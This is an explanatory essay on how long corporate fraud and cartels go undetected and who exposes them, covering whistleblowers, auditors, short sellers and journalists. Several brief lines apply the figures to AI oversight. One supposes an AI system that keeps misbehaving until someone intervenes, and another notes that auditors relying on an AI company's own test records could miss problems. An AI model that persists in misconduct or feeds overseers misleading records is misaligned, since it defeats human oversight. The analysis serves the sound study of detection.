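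Another method comes from ecology. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably took about half the population. Ormosi adapted this method to cartels in *A tip of the iceberg?*. According to Galano and García Oré, he estimated that the probability of detection in the European Union was 10 to 20 percent.

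The newest work mostly tries to find hidden fraud rather than measure it. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies companies in a part of the Greek energy market prone to tax evasion. Its model treats a company with no confirmed fraud as unknown instead of honest. It also estimates how many frauds have gone undetected.

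A test on simulated data shows that such an estimate is not very reliable. The researchers created 30 fraudulent companies and hid ten of them, so the true undetected share was 33 percent. The model estimated 23 percent, almost exactly the 24 percent that the researchers had assumed before showing it any data. The model was better at ranking companies by risk. Of the six real companies it ranked highest, tax inspectors had already re-examined two for other reasons and found that both had broken the rules. The authority chose the other four for inspection.

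Other fraud detection systems depend on the assumption that the Greek study avoids. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) used records of Chinese listed companies to train software to recognize fraud. On the main stock market, half of the known violations had gone undetected for at least two years, and the longest for 16. Because only 2.2 percent of cases took more than eight years to detect, the researchers treated any company with no recorded fraud for eight years as clean. But the 2.2 percent covers only frauds that were eventually caught. A company whose fraud was never caught would be labeled clean, and the software would learn from that wrong label.

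### How the missing cases change the estimate

If bias in the fraud data is about as large as in the example of easy and hard cases, it changes the starting estimates only modestly. The median for false accounts would rise from 18–24 months to about 22–29 months. If the missing cases were mostly brief, the median would fall instead.

The effect is much larger for misconduct that doesn't stop by itself. In the example, caught cartels lasted four years on average, partly because many of the others collapsed before the authorities could find them. If no cartel ever collapsed, discovery would take an average of 3.3 years for the easy cases and 20 years for the hard ones, or nearly 12 years overall, so the records of caught cases would be a poor guide to how long such cartels could stay hidden.

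We can roughly make this adjustment for false accounts. Suppose that all frauds have the same constant rates of being discovered and of stopping unnoticed, and that one-third end through discovery while the rest stop unnoticed. The discovery rate is then a third of the total rate at which frauds end. If only discovery could end a fraud, the median time to discovery would triple, from 18–24 months to 4.5–6 years. The confidence interval around one-third widens that range to about 3–8 years. The longer estimate would also suit an AI system that kept misbehaving until somebody intervened.

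The adjustment is less certain for occupational fraud, because nobody has run an equivalent of the Andersen experiment on dishonest employees. If investigators also catch only a third of them, the 12-month median in ACFE's survey would rise to three years for an employee who never stopped voluntarily.

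## Who exposes corporate fraud, and what makes insiders speak?

A fraud that never stops on its own lasts until somebody exposes it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), which preceded their Arthur Andersen study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to identify who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004.

### Tracing each fraud to its first revealer

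The researchers started with 2,171 shareholder class actions and kept the 501 that concerned American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed suits that judges had dismissed, settlements below $3 million and a few special types of case, such as disputes over mutual fund trading. Finally, they dropped 14 cases in which managers had made optimistic forecasts and could not have known that things would go badly.

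For each remaining case, Dyck and colleagues searched a news database, which returned about 800 articles on average. A law student and at least one of the economists separately judged who had started the process that exposed the fraud, and the economists repeated the exercise a year later. They did not always credit the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for her warnings.

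The researchers checked their dates against share prices, which fell by about 20 percent on average in the two days around each revelation. The drop suggests that they had the right day, but they could still have credited the wrong person. A journalist who broke a story might have had a secret tip from an employee, in which case the study would undercount the employees who exposed fraud.

In 64 of the 216 cases the company's own management or board revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152. Its last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

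| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Media | 20 | 13% | 24% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| External auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| SEC | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 4% |
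| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

No single group dominates in exposing corporate fraud. Banks revealed none of the cases, even though they lend to these companies and see much of their finances. The media's share nearly doubles when larger frauds are given more weight, probably because a scoop about a famous company does more for a journalist's reputation.

The figure for short sellers is an inference. News articles identified them as the source in only five cases, but short sellers have good reasons to stay anonymous, since a company may sue them or cut off their access to information. The researchers therefore used short interest, the number of shares that investors have sold short and not yet bought back. If average short interest over the three months before the revelation was more than three standard deviations above its level in the previous year, they credited short sellers with exposing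 the fraud. A standard deviation measures how much a figure normally varies, so only very unusual activity met this threshold.

The rule reassigned 17 cases to short sellers, including ten that had been credited to the companies' own managers and boards. It may credit short sellers with too many cases, because a jump in short selling shows that some investors expected bad news, not that they exposed it. Short sellers could have exposed anywhere from five to 22 of the frauds, or more if some kept their positions small. Employees' share is 17 or 18 percent with or without the rule.

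### Why fraud examiners report a different ranking

People who speak up play a much larger role in ACFE's 2026 survey. Tips revealed 43 percent of the frauds, the employer's internal auditors found 15 percent, and managers found 13 percent through reviews. No other channel accounted for more than 5 percent. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent.

Much of the difference comes from the type of fraud. In ACFE's cases the employer is usually the victim and wants to know about the fraud. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal reporting system most often told their direct supervisor, which is sensible when a colleague is stealing but much less useful when the supervisor's own bosses are falsifying the accounts.

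The two studies also leave out different cases. Dyck and colleagues studied only frauds that became public and led to a substantial lawsuit. A false entry that internal auditors caught and corrected before the accounts came out would not appear in their data. They acknowledge that their count of internal detections must be far too low, and they exclude internal cases from most of their analysis.

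The two sources also use different categories. ACFE's "tip" describes how the information arrived, while the older study classifies frauds by who revealed them, so a customer's complaint is a tip in one and a client's revelation in the other. The figures for employees are easier to compare. Employee tips started about 24 percent of ACFE's cases (55 percent of the 43 percent that began with a tip), while employees revealed 12 percent of all 216 corporate frauds. Employees therefore seem to expose about twice as large a share of frauds against their employer as of frauds by it, although the samples are two decades apart and the older one probably misses some secret tips.

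### Access and incentive

Auditors and the SEC have an official role in policing company accounts. Together they revealed 26 of the 152 frauds, as many as employees, most of whom had no such role. Lawyers can earn large fees from shareholder suits, and shareholders have their own money at risk, but each group revealed only five.

Dyck and colleagues explain this pattern by how easily someone can learn of a fraud and what they gain by revealing it. Employees come across fraud in the course of their work. At Northeast Utilities, an electricity company, an engineer encountered misconduct by management while trying to maintain safety standards. But a short seller or analyst has to search through financial reports and industry trends, and most of the companies they look at will be honest.

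The researchers tested this with a statistical model of which of the ten groups in the table revealed each fraud. If every group were equally likely to reveal a fraud, each would have a 10 percent chance. A group with a direct financial reward was 23 percentage points more likely to reveal it, and a group whose members' careers could benefit was 11.5 points more likely. A group without inside access was 15 points less likely.

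Giving large frauds more weight made the access effect statistically indistinguishable from zero, perhaps because a big enough fraud justifies the cost of a long outside investigation. The estimates also depend on very few groups. Only employees and auditors counted as having inside access, and only short sellers and health-care employees counted as having a financial reward, so the estimated effects could reflect anything else these groups have in common.

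Health care offers a more direct test of whether rewards lead insiders to speak. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. The government pays for a large share of American health care, so health-care employees are more likely to qualify for a reward. Employees revealed 7 of the 17 health-care frauds (41 percent), compared with 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14 percent).

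A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but 17 cases are too few to measure it precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for the health-care figure runs from roughly 22 to 64 percent.

Dyck and colleagues tested two reasons other than money why health-care employees might be more likely to reveal fraud, and neither fully explained the difference. People in closely regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing, but employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to reveal fraud. Health-care companies might also have fewer layers of management, which would let more employees see what executives do. Employees did reveal less fraud in industries with more layers, but health-care employees were still more likely to reveal it after the researchers accounted for this.

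They also did not find that rewards had led to many baseless accusations. In health care, 13 of 30 shareholder suits (43%) were dismissed or settled cheaply, compared with 272 of 471 (58%) in other industries. These figures are weak evidence of how many false tips the government received, because lawyers file shareholder suits in response to falling share prices.

Even in health care, some whistleblowers had motives other than the reward. Weston Smith, a vice president at HealthSouth, came forward apparently to limit his legal liability, and still received a 27-month sentence. At PhyCor, doctors employed by the company wanted better working conditions. The reward probably explains some of the gap between 41 and 14 percent, but not all of it.

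### What speaking up costs

In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower reported that the employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Ten of the 27 employee cases in this part of the study had no named whistleblower, which suggests that many whistleblowers expected such treatment.

The 82 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the risk a typical employee would face by speaking up. Employees who expected the worst probably stayed silent, which would make the figure too low. But it could also be too high, because people who lose their jobs over an accusation are more likely to sue or talk to a reporter, and so to appear in the news articles the researchers read, than people whose complaints the company handled decently.

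A few whistleblowers received large rewards, with three settled False Claims Act cases paying $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The money took five to ten years to arrive. Jim Alderson, who received the largest sum for exposing fraud at the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and lived in five towns over the next ten years.

Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, had no such law to help him. He tried to sell Dynegy's shares short but stopped when he realized this broke insider-trading rules. He then gave information to a short seller, who did not pay him, and to a lawyer, who gave him only a small consulting contract. A newspaper refused to pay him, and the government would not hire him as a consultant. Beatty could not find another job, and somebody broke into his home.

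People who expose fraud for a living face milder consequences, and sometimes gain. Of 17 journalists who revealed frauds, three were promoted within a year and none was demoted, while 12 percent of comparable colleagues were demoted. Auditors did worse. Half of those who revealed a fraud lost the client around that time, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose clients' frauds came out in other ways.

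In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees of listed companies more protection against dismissal, but no reward for reporting fraud. The share of frauds that employees revealed fell from 18 percent before the act to 13 percent after it. Dyck and colleagues conclude that protection alone did not encourage people to speak, and note that a protected job is worth little if the company goes bankrupt or colleagues shun the whistleblower.

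I would not put much weight on that fall.

It is based on only five employee cases after the act, and the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent over the same period. When one group reveals more frauds, every other group's share falls, even if its members speak up as often as before.

### Rewards for reporting to the SEC

Dyck and colleagues proposed extending rewards to corporate fraud in general, and in 2010 Congress did so. The SEC now pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. By late 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

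The total the SEC awards to whistleblowers varies widely from year to year. It awarded over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024 and about $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2026 it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). Nearly a third of the 2026 total went to one person, in a case where a company had misled investors about the success of one of its units (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip*).

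Most people who send the SEC a tip receive no award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from two people. Excluding those two people's tips, the SEC made roughly one award for every 300 tips. The comparison is loose because awards usually relate to tips from earlier years. Only 11 percent of the tips concerned misconduct in company disclosures and accounts, the kind that Dyck and colleagues studied.

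Future awards also depend on how many cases the SEC brings. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026 and that the money defendants were ordered to pay fell to about $1.1 billion. If that decline lasts, whistleblowers will have fewer penalties from which to claim a share.

Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty could in principle lengthen the detection lag, because an insider who waits for the fraud to grow may receive a bigger award. The SEC counters this by paying less to people who wait unreasonably long to report, and it reduced eight awards for that reason in fiscal 2025.

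The program covers only violations of securities law. An engineer at an AI company who reported a dangerous fault in a model could not claim an award unless the company had also broken those laws, for instance by misleading investors about the fault.

### Do tips speed up detection?

Whistleblowers seem to help regulators once a case reaches them. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared enforcement cases with and without a whistleblower. In the cases with one, regulators began proceedings sooner, penalties were higher, and executives' prison sentences were longer.

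An earlier version of the study covered 1,133 companies that faced enforcement between 1978 and 2012, 145 of which had at least one whistleblower complaint, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. According to a summary from the legal publisher JD Supra, that version estimated that whistleblowers added more than $16 billion in penalties but lengthened investigation and enforcement by ten months on average, perhaps because they gave officials more to investigate. The two versions need not conflict, since proceedings can begin sooner and still take longer to finish.

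Neither result shows that whistleblowers shorten the detection lag, which runs from the start of the fraud. The link with penalties could also arise because people are more willing to report the worst frauds. The researchers controlled for the number and type of violations, but insiders may know things about a fraud's severity that these measures don't capture.

An accusation may also curb misconduct without public exposure. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) compared companies that had faced whistleblower allegations with similar companies that had not. Misreporting fell at the accused companies and stayed lower for at least two years.

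Most employees who report a problem do so inside the company. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. In their sample, a one standard deviation increase in use of internal reporting systems was associated with 3.8 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1 percent less paid in settlements, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

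A large number of reports therefore doesn't reliably indicate a dishonest company, and an unused hotline may mean only that staff are afraid or expect nothing to happen. But the finding does not prove that reporting prevents lawsuits. Stubben and Welch, quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment*, note that companies with weaker governance and controls use their reporting systems less. Those weaknesses could cause both the low number of reports and the lawsuits.

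The same problem affects ACFE's comparison of organizations with and without hotlines or other formal reporting systems. The median fraud lasted 11 months in organizations with such a system and 17 months in those without. If the system caused the whole difference and the chance of discovery were constant over time, it would raise the monthly discovery rate from about 4 percent to about 6 percent.

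The true effect of hotlines is probably smaller, because an organization that sets one up is also likely to train its staff, employ internal auditors and monitor its payments, any of which could expose a fraud sooner. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, points out that legislators and regulators give companies incentives to have hotlines, and companies that respond to those incentives may be more careful in other ways too.

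A hotline can also change which frauds are detected. It might expose many small thefts that began only a few months earlier and that nobody would otherwise have found. The median duration of detected frauds would then fall, even if every long-running fraud lasted as long as before.

In ACFE's data, frauds detected through a tip had lasted a median of 12 months, the same as frauds overall. The median was seven months for frauds detected by automated transaction monitoring and six for those detected by surveillance. Monitoring may look faster partly because it catches simpler frauds and leaves the difficult ones for someone to report. To isolate the effect of a hotline, researchers would need to introduce one at randomly chosen branches of an organization, then compare how long frauds last and how many are detected there with the results at the other branches.

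## Why do auditors find so few frauds?

External audits were the first to detect only 2 to 3 percent of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 survey, even though 83 percent of the victims had an outside firm audit their financial statements. The frauds these audits caught first had lasted a median of 18 months, compared with 12 months for all frauds.

If about 6 percent of ongoing frauds are discovered each month, and auditors make 3 percent of those discoveries, then auditors find roughly 0.2 percent of ongoing frauds a month. An annual audit would therefore have about a one in 50 chance of being the first to find a fraud in progress, and less if many frauds are never discovered. The chance is so low largely because auditors are not trying to find out whether anyone is stealing.

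### What an audit checks

A financial audit tests whether a company's accounts are right to within a margin. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the main international rules for audits. Its current fraud standard, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), or ISA 240 (Revised), requires auditors to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement due to fraud. This means a high level of confidence but not certainty. The company's managers and board have the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud.

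A misstatement is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Suppose an auditor sets the materiality threshold for a large manufacturer at $5 million. The median loss in ACFE's survey was $104,000, so 48 frauds of that size could run at once without reaching the threshold. Auditors ordinarily treat any fraud by senior management as material, whatever its size, but they have to find it first, and the threshold affects where they look.

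Auditors also check only a sample of transactions. If a company records 10,000 invoices in a year, 20 of them fake, and the auditor draws 100 at random, the chance of drawing at least one fake is about 18 percent. If the same fraud continues for five years, the chance of drawing at least one fake in that time is about 63 percent. In practice auditors concentrate on large or unusual items, which helps unless the offender knows what size they consider large and keeps the fake invoices below it.

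An auditor who samples a fake invoice may not recognize it as fake. The auditor compares each sampled entry with supporting documents, most of which the company supplies. Those documents may be entirely false, or they may be genuine paper records that somebody has altered, as in 33 percent of ACFE's cases. If a forged invoice passes inspection nine times out of ten, the chance of catching the fraud falls to about 2 percent a year, or 10 percent over five years.

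Under the IAASB's standard, an auditor who has reason to doubt a document must investigate. Warning signs include invoice numbers out of sequence and an electronic file edited after its supposed completion date. But auditors don't have to perform procedures designed specifically to find forgeries, so they may never test a good one. An auditor of an AI company who relied on test records supplied by that company would have the same problem.

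Auditors can avoid relying on the company's documents by asking a third party directly, such as writing to a bank to confirm a balance or to a customer to confirm a debt. This fails if the company provides a false address or the person who replies is part of the fraud. Wirecard's auditor, EY, had trouble establishing whether money supposedly held in Asia existed.

Collusion can defeat other checks too. Auditors must follow up when managers and staff give inconsistent answers, but people who are colluding can agree on their answers in advance. Senior managers can also override controls, so auditors must test accounting entries for signs of manipulation in every audit, even when the managers seem honest.

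Some false figures are hard to tell from bad guesses. For example, a company has to estimate how many of its customers will never pay. If the estimate turns out to be far too optimistic, it may have been dishonest or just mistaken.

### Internal auditors find more

Internal auditors work for the organization and can examine its operations throughout the year, including amounts far too small to affect the published accounts. They were the first to detect 15 percent of the frauds in ACFE's survey, after a median of 12 months. The frauds that external auditors detected were larger, with a median loss of more than $300,000, as one would expect if materiality guides their work.

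External auditors do somewhat better when the accounts are false. They revealed 16 of the 216 corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, or about 7 percent. Internal auditors are probably less useful against that kind of fraud, because the executives who commit it may control the auditors' budgets and careers.

Frauds lasted a median of 12 months at organizations with external audits of their accounts and 15 months at those without. The gap was wider for internal audit departments (12 months against 18) and wider still for surprise audits (8 against 16). As with hotlines, organizations that use these controls probably differ from those that don't in other ways. Still, surprise plausibly helps, because an offender who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them.

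### Do audits end frauds that auditors don't report?

Counting who first exposed each fraud may understate what auditors contribute. In the SEC cases that Black and colleagues studied, misstatements were more likely to end around certain audit events. The researchers suggest that auditors and stock analysts produce warning signs that others act on.

Their theory starts with an observer who has a probability *p* of noticing something suspicious each time the company publishes accounts. If any warning leads someone to intervene, the fraud lasts an average of 1/*p* periods. With several independent observers, the average becomes:

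mean duration = 1 / [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…]

An observer with a 10 percent chance of detecting a fraud each quarter takes an average of ten quarters to find it. Adding a second, equally good observer cuts the average to 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3 quarters. The benefit is smaller if both tend to notice the same things, as an auditor and an analyst who relies on audited accounts might.

To test the theory, the researchers narrowed more than 900 SEC cases from 1982 to 2012 down to 191, covering 1,439 false quarters. For each quarter, their model estimates the hazard rate, which is the chance that a misstatement that has lasted until then will end. The table shows the estimates for a misstatement in its sixth quarter. The starting rates differ because the rows come from different versions of the model.

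| What changes | Hazard rate without it | Hazard rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end audit, ordinary report | 11.7% | 17.2% |
| Year-end audit, report with explanatory language | 11.7% | 38.4% |
| Change of auditor announced in the past year | 10.4% | 18.8% |
| At least one analyst follows the company | 6.6% | 12.3% |
| One analyst stops following it | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| One more analyst starts following it | 13.7% | 11.0% |

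Auditors examine annual accounts in full but review quarterly accounts more lightly, so any effect of the audit is most likely to appear in the fourth quarter of the financial year. An ordinary audit seems to do little to end misstatements. If a misstatement had an 11.7 percent chance of ending in each quarter, it would have a 39 percent chance of ending within a year. Raising the fourth-quarter chance to 17.2 percent increases the chance for the year to only 43 percent.

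The figure rises to 58 percent when the auditor approves the accounts but adds explanatory language to the report. These comments often concern something routine, such as a change in accounting rules. Some may reflect an auditor's unease, though the study can't show what the auditor was thinking.

The estimate for a change of auditor excludes changes caused by mergers or Arthur Andersen's collapse. The effect of a change was larger when the company disclosed that its auditor had resigned. The new auditor's first year-end audit had no detectable additional effect, so the announcement itself may have prompted people to look more closely. There was also no sign that the largest audit firms, which handled 80 percent of the audits, ended frauds sooner than smaller ones.

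The results for analysts look contradictory, since having one analyst is associated with a higher chance that a fraud ends, but adding another is associated with a lower chance. Black and colleagues suggest that analysts avoid companies they distrust, so new coverage reassures investors and a departure worries them. Analysts might also leave because a company is already in trouble. When the researchers included analysts' arrivals and departures in the same model, only departures had a statistically significant effect.

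Preparation by managers appears to matter more than most outside scrutiny. In the sixth quarter of a misstatement, the hazard rate was 19.6 percentage points lower if the misstatement had begun in the first quarter of the year, which suggests planning. Complexity had a smaller effect, with a rate 3.8 points lower when three areas of the accounts were false than when one was. Misstatements of revenue or operating costs tended to end sooner, perhaps because investors watch those figures closely.

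The design can't establish that audits caused any of these frauds to end, and its hazard rate counts voluntary endings as well as discoveries. The way the SEC dates misconduct could also affect the timing in the data. Of the misstatements, 57 percent began in a first quarter and 38 percent ended in a fourth, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance for each. If the SEC tends to describe misconduct in whole financial years, its records would overstate both figures.

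That would not explain the effect of explanatory language, which is the best evidence that auditors contribute something. But an auditor might add explanatory language, or resign, because a fraud is already unraveling. The sample also contains only frauds that the SEC caught. Black and colleagues expect the same factors to matter in other frauds, but they can't test this with their data.

### The cost of objecting

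An auditor who does notice something has a financial reason to keep quiet, because the client pays the fee. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, half of the auditors who revealed a fraud lost the client, whereas only 5 percent of large companies changed auditors in a year. When an auditor who had spoken up was replaced, the company initiated the change in 91 percent of cases.

Suppose a fraud has a one-third chance of coming out without the auditor's help, and that about 15 percent of auditors lose the client if it does and 5 percent otherwise. An auditor who keeps quiet then has about an 8 percent chance of losing the client (a third of 15 percent plus two-thirds of 5 percent), compared with 50 percent for an auditor who speaks up. This comparison leaves out lawsuits and damage to the auditor's reputation, which both make silence riskier.

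Client frauds do modest damage to an audit firm's reputation. Before Andersen's collapse, an audit firm with 3.6 more client frauds over three years was about 5 percentage points less likely to win a company that was changing auditors. Audit firms that revealed the fraud themselves had no statistically significant gain in new clients. Andersen even promoted a partner whom the SEC had suspended for improper conduct in the firm's audit of Waste Management, a refuse company.

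The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave a committee of independent directors the power to hire and dismiss auditors, and stopped audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. It also expanded auditors' work on internal controls, and a new auditing standard increased their responsibility for detecting fraud.

Auditors revealed about seven of the 114 frauds that came to light before the act (6 percent) and about nine of the 38 that came to light afterwards (24 percent). Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but so many rules changed at once that nobody can say which mattered. Some of the increase may also have been temporary, because Andersen's former clients received extra scrutiny in those years.

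### What auditors must do now

ISA 240 (Revised) applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. For a company whose financial year matches the calendar year, the first audit under it will cover 2027 and finish in 2028. According to the IAASB, more than 130 jurisdictions use its standards. Britain's version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, takes effect on the same date, as does Australia's, which the AUASB (2025) announced. Audits of listed companies in the United States follow separate rules.

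The most promising change concerns whistleblowers. Auditors must now find out how the company's reporting program works, if it has one, and how managers deal with allegations. Once an auditor learns of an allegation, it counts as suspected fraud and the auditor must follow it up. This could help auditors learn what employees know. At present they often hear little. In ACFE's survey, organizations told their external auditor about only 9 percent of the frauds they had discovered.

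The revised standard also requires auditors to avoid favoring evidence that supports management, to make some of their tests unpredictable, and to reconsider before finishing whether they have enough evidence about fraud. For listed companies, the published audit report must identify the most important fraud-related matters under a clear heading. These requirements don't create a general duty to authenticate documents, so a convincing forgery could still pass.

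The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, reported in January 2025 that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence about one or more fraud risks in 23 of the 32 audits it examined. Dutch audit reports already include a section on fraud, and in ten of the audits this section was incorrect and made the auditor's work look better than it was. The AFM had said in 2022 that it suspected auditors were not adequately meeting their responsibilities on fraud, and it concluded that its reviews confirmed this.

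In a November 2025 follow-up, the AFM looked at 12 audits by six firms and found that the firms had become better at analyzing fraud risks, that is, at working out how and where a fraud might occur. But the failures in the 23 audits came later, when auditors had identified a risk and needed to gather evidence about it. The follow-up did not show whether evidence gathering had improved.

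## What do short sellers and journalists add?

An auditor who exposes a fraud often loses the client, but a short seller who exposes one can make a large profit. Suppose an investor believes that a company's accounts are false. She borrows 1,000 of its shares and sells them at $50 each, for a total of $50,000. A year later the fraud comes out and the price drops to $30. She buys 1,000 shares for $30,000, returns them to the lender and keeps $20,000, less the borrowing fee. At 5 percent a year on the original $50,000, the fee is $2,500.

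Activist short sellers bet against a company and then publish their case against it. They gain more if the news is worse, and sooner if they make it public themselves. An ordinary shareholder who discovered a fraud could at most avoid a loss, by selling before anyone else noticed.

### How outsiders look for fraud

Short sellers and journalists usually start with public filings, because anyone can read them and false figures are hard to keep consistent. If a company's sales rise 40 percent in a year but the cash it collects from customers rises only 5 percent, the customers may be paying late, or some of them may not exist. An investigator can then compare the filings with something the company doesn't control, such as a supplier's accounts or the number of trucks leaving a factory. Former employees can explain what the figures leave out, though some hold a grudge that could bias what they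 say.

Journalists work in much the same way. In *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007), the journalism magazine CJR reports that Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the *San Francisco Chronicle*, described searching regulatory filings and interviewing a company's former employees, competitors and suppliers. In the mid-1990s he noticed an advertisement for specialized computer equipment at liquidation prices that gave only a telephone number. He called and reached a Silicon Valley company that was quietly closing a line of business while telling investors it was doing well.

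### Short interest before a fraud comes out

Short sellers seem to notice many frauds long before the public does. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied companies that had misrepresented their accounts. Abnormal short interest, meaning short selling above the level expected for such a company, rose steadily over the 19 months before the misconduct became public, and it rose most when the misconduct was severe.

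Nineteen months is a long warning, given that the median company in the SEC cases issued false accounts for 24 months. But heavy selling at a minority of companies could raise the average, so the rise doesn't show that short sellers spotted every fraud that early. Some sellers may also have been betting against a weak business without suspecting fraud. Struggling companies have more reason to falsify their accounts, so sellers who target weak businesses would often be betting against fraudulent ones too.

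Frauds that attracted more short selling were discovered sooner. Short sellers may speed up discovery, or they may be drawn to clumsy frauds that would have been discovered early anyway.

Short selling can help other investors even while a fraud stays hidden. Suppose honest accounts would support a share price of $30 and false ones push it to $50. If short selling holds the price to $45, someone who buys the share loses $15 instead of $20 when the truth comes out. Karpoff and Lou found that short selling reduced the inflation in share prices when companies misstated their earnings.

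### An experiment that barely changed short selling

From May 2005 to July 2007, the SEC ran a randomized trial that looked capable of separating cause from coincidence. It lifted certain limits on short selling for about a third of the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large American companies. On the New York Stock Exchange, the main limit was the uptick rule, which kept short sellers from pushing a falling price down further. If the last sale was at $28.05 and the best bid was $28.00, a short seller could not accept the bid and had to wait for a buyer at $28.05.

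Fang, Huang and Karpoff (2016) reported in *Short Selling and Earnings Management* that the exempt companies became more likely to be caught for frauds that had begun before the trial. These companies also did less to make their reported profits look better, but returned to their earlier behavior when the trial ended. The fraud result seems to be what a causal test should provide because, like the Arthur Andersen study, it covers only frauds already under way.

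But lifting the limits had almost no effect on short selling. Black, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, estimated that the change raised short interest by 0.04 percent of a company's shares, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their margin of error makes a rise of more than about 0.3 percent of shares unlikely. They also did not find that share prices fell at the exempt companies relative to the others.

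By 2005 the limits on short selling were a minor burden. The uptick rule delayed a trade by minutes, which hardly matters to someone prepared to wait a year for a fraud to emerge, and venues handling around 40 percent of Nasdaq share volume didn't apply the equivalent rule.

Managers might still have behaved better out of fear. Black, Desai and colleagues searched the business press and every comment letter sent to the SEC about the trial, and found no sign that managers had objected to it. They also retested the finding about managers flattering profits. It held up with the original data and method but disappeared when they slightly changed how companies were matched for comparison. Fang and colleagues defended their work against an earlier draft of this criticism, and the critics responded in an *Internet Appendix*.

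The fraud result has the same weakness, because it is hard to see how short sellers could have exposed more frauds without selling more shares short. The trial is therefore weak evidence for or against the idea that short selling shortens the detection lag. A better test would need a rule that actually prevented short selling in some companies' shares.

### How often reporters get there first

*The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (Miller, 2006) provides the main evidence on journalists. Miller searched nearly 8,000 publications for the earliest allegation of each of 263 accounting frauds that the SEC acted on between 1987 and 2002. In 75 cases (29 percent), the press reported the allegation before either the company or the SEC announced anything.

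Most of those articles repeated information from other sources, such as an analyst's research or a shareholder lawsuit. Reporters did substantial original work in just over 10 percent of the 263 cases. Similarly, Dyck and colleagues credited the media with revealing 20 of 216 corporate frauds, or 9 percent. The 216 include frauds that the companies revealed themselves.

Share prices fell by 12.6 percent on average when the press published new information, according to CJR, but hardly moved when it repeated allegations already in public. Investors had evidently heard those allegations before, though repeating them can still alert a regulator or a worried employee who had missed them.

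Very few people did the original reporting. Greenberg wrote five of the 75 stories, and no other reporter in the study wrote more than one. The *Wall Street Journal* and its sister news service published 14, though Miller didn't separate the stories they uncovered themselves from those they relayed. Local publications ran 23, more than the wire services and trade press combined.

The 29 percent figure could overstate or understate what reporters contribute. CJR cites an SEC official's estimate from the early 1990s that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press. If so, some frauds entered Miller's sample only because a reporter had written about them, which would inflate the share. But the sample leaves out any fraud that the press exposed and the SEC never pursued. It also can't show how many honest companies reporters accused.

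### Why journalists matter most in large cases

Readership, as well as journalists' career hopes, may help explain why the media expose a larger share of the costliest frauds. A long investigation costs a newspaper about as much whether the company is famous or obscure, but a story about a famous one attracts far more readers. According to Talking Biz News' *Harvard prof*, Miller found a clear bias in the types of companies the press chose to scrutinize, but no evidence that advertising revenue influenced the coverage.

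Cause and effect may also run the other way, with publicity making the penalties larger. Some evidence comes from lawsuits over backdated stock options, which companies had recorded as if they were granted on an earlier day, when the share price was lower. This made the options more valuable to the executives who received them. Erik Lie, a finance professor, found the pattern statistically in 2005, and the *Wall Street Journal* built a series on his work in 2006 and 2007. Dain Donelson studied the resulting shareholder lawsuits and concluded that media coverage is an important part of holding executives accountable (University of Iowa, 2021). Lie's work ended the detection lag, and the newspaper may have done more to shorten the response lag.

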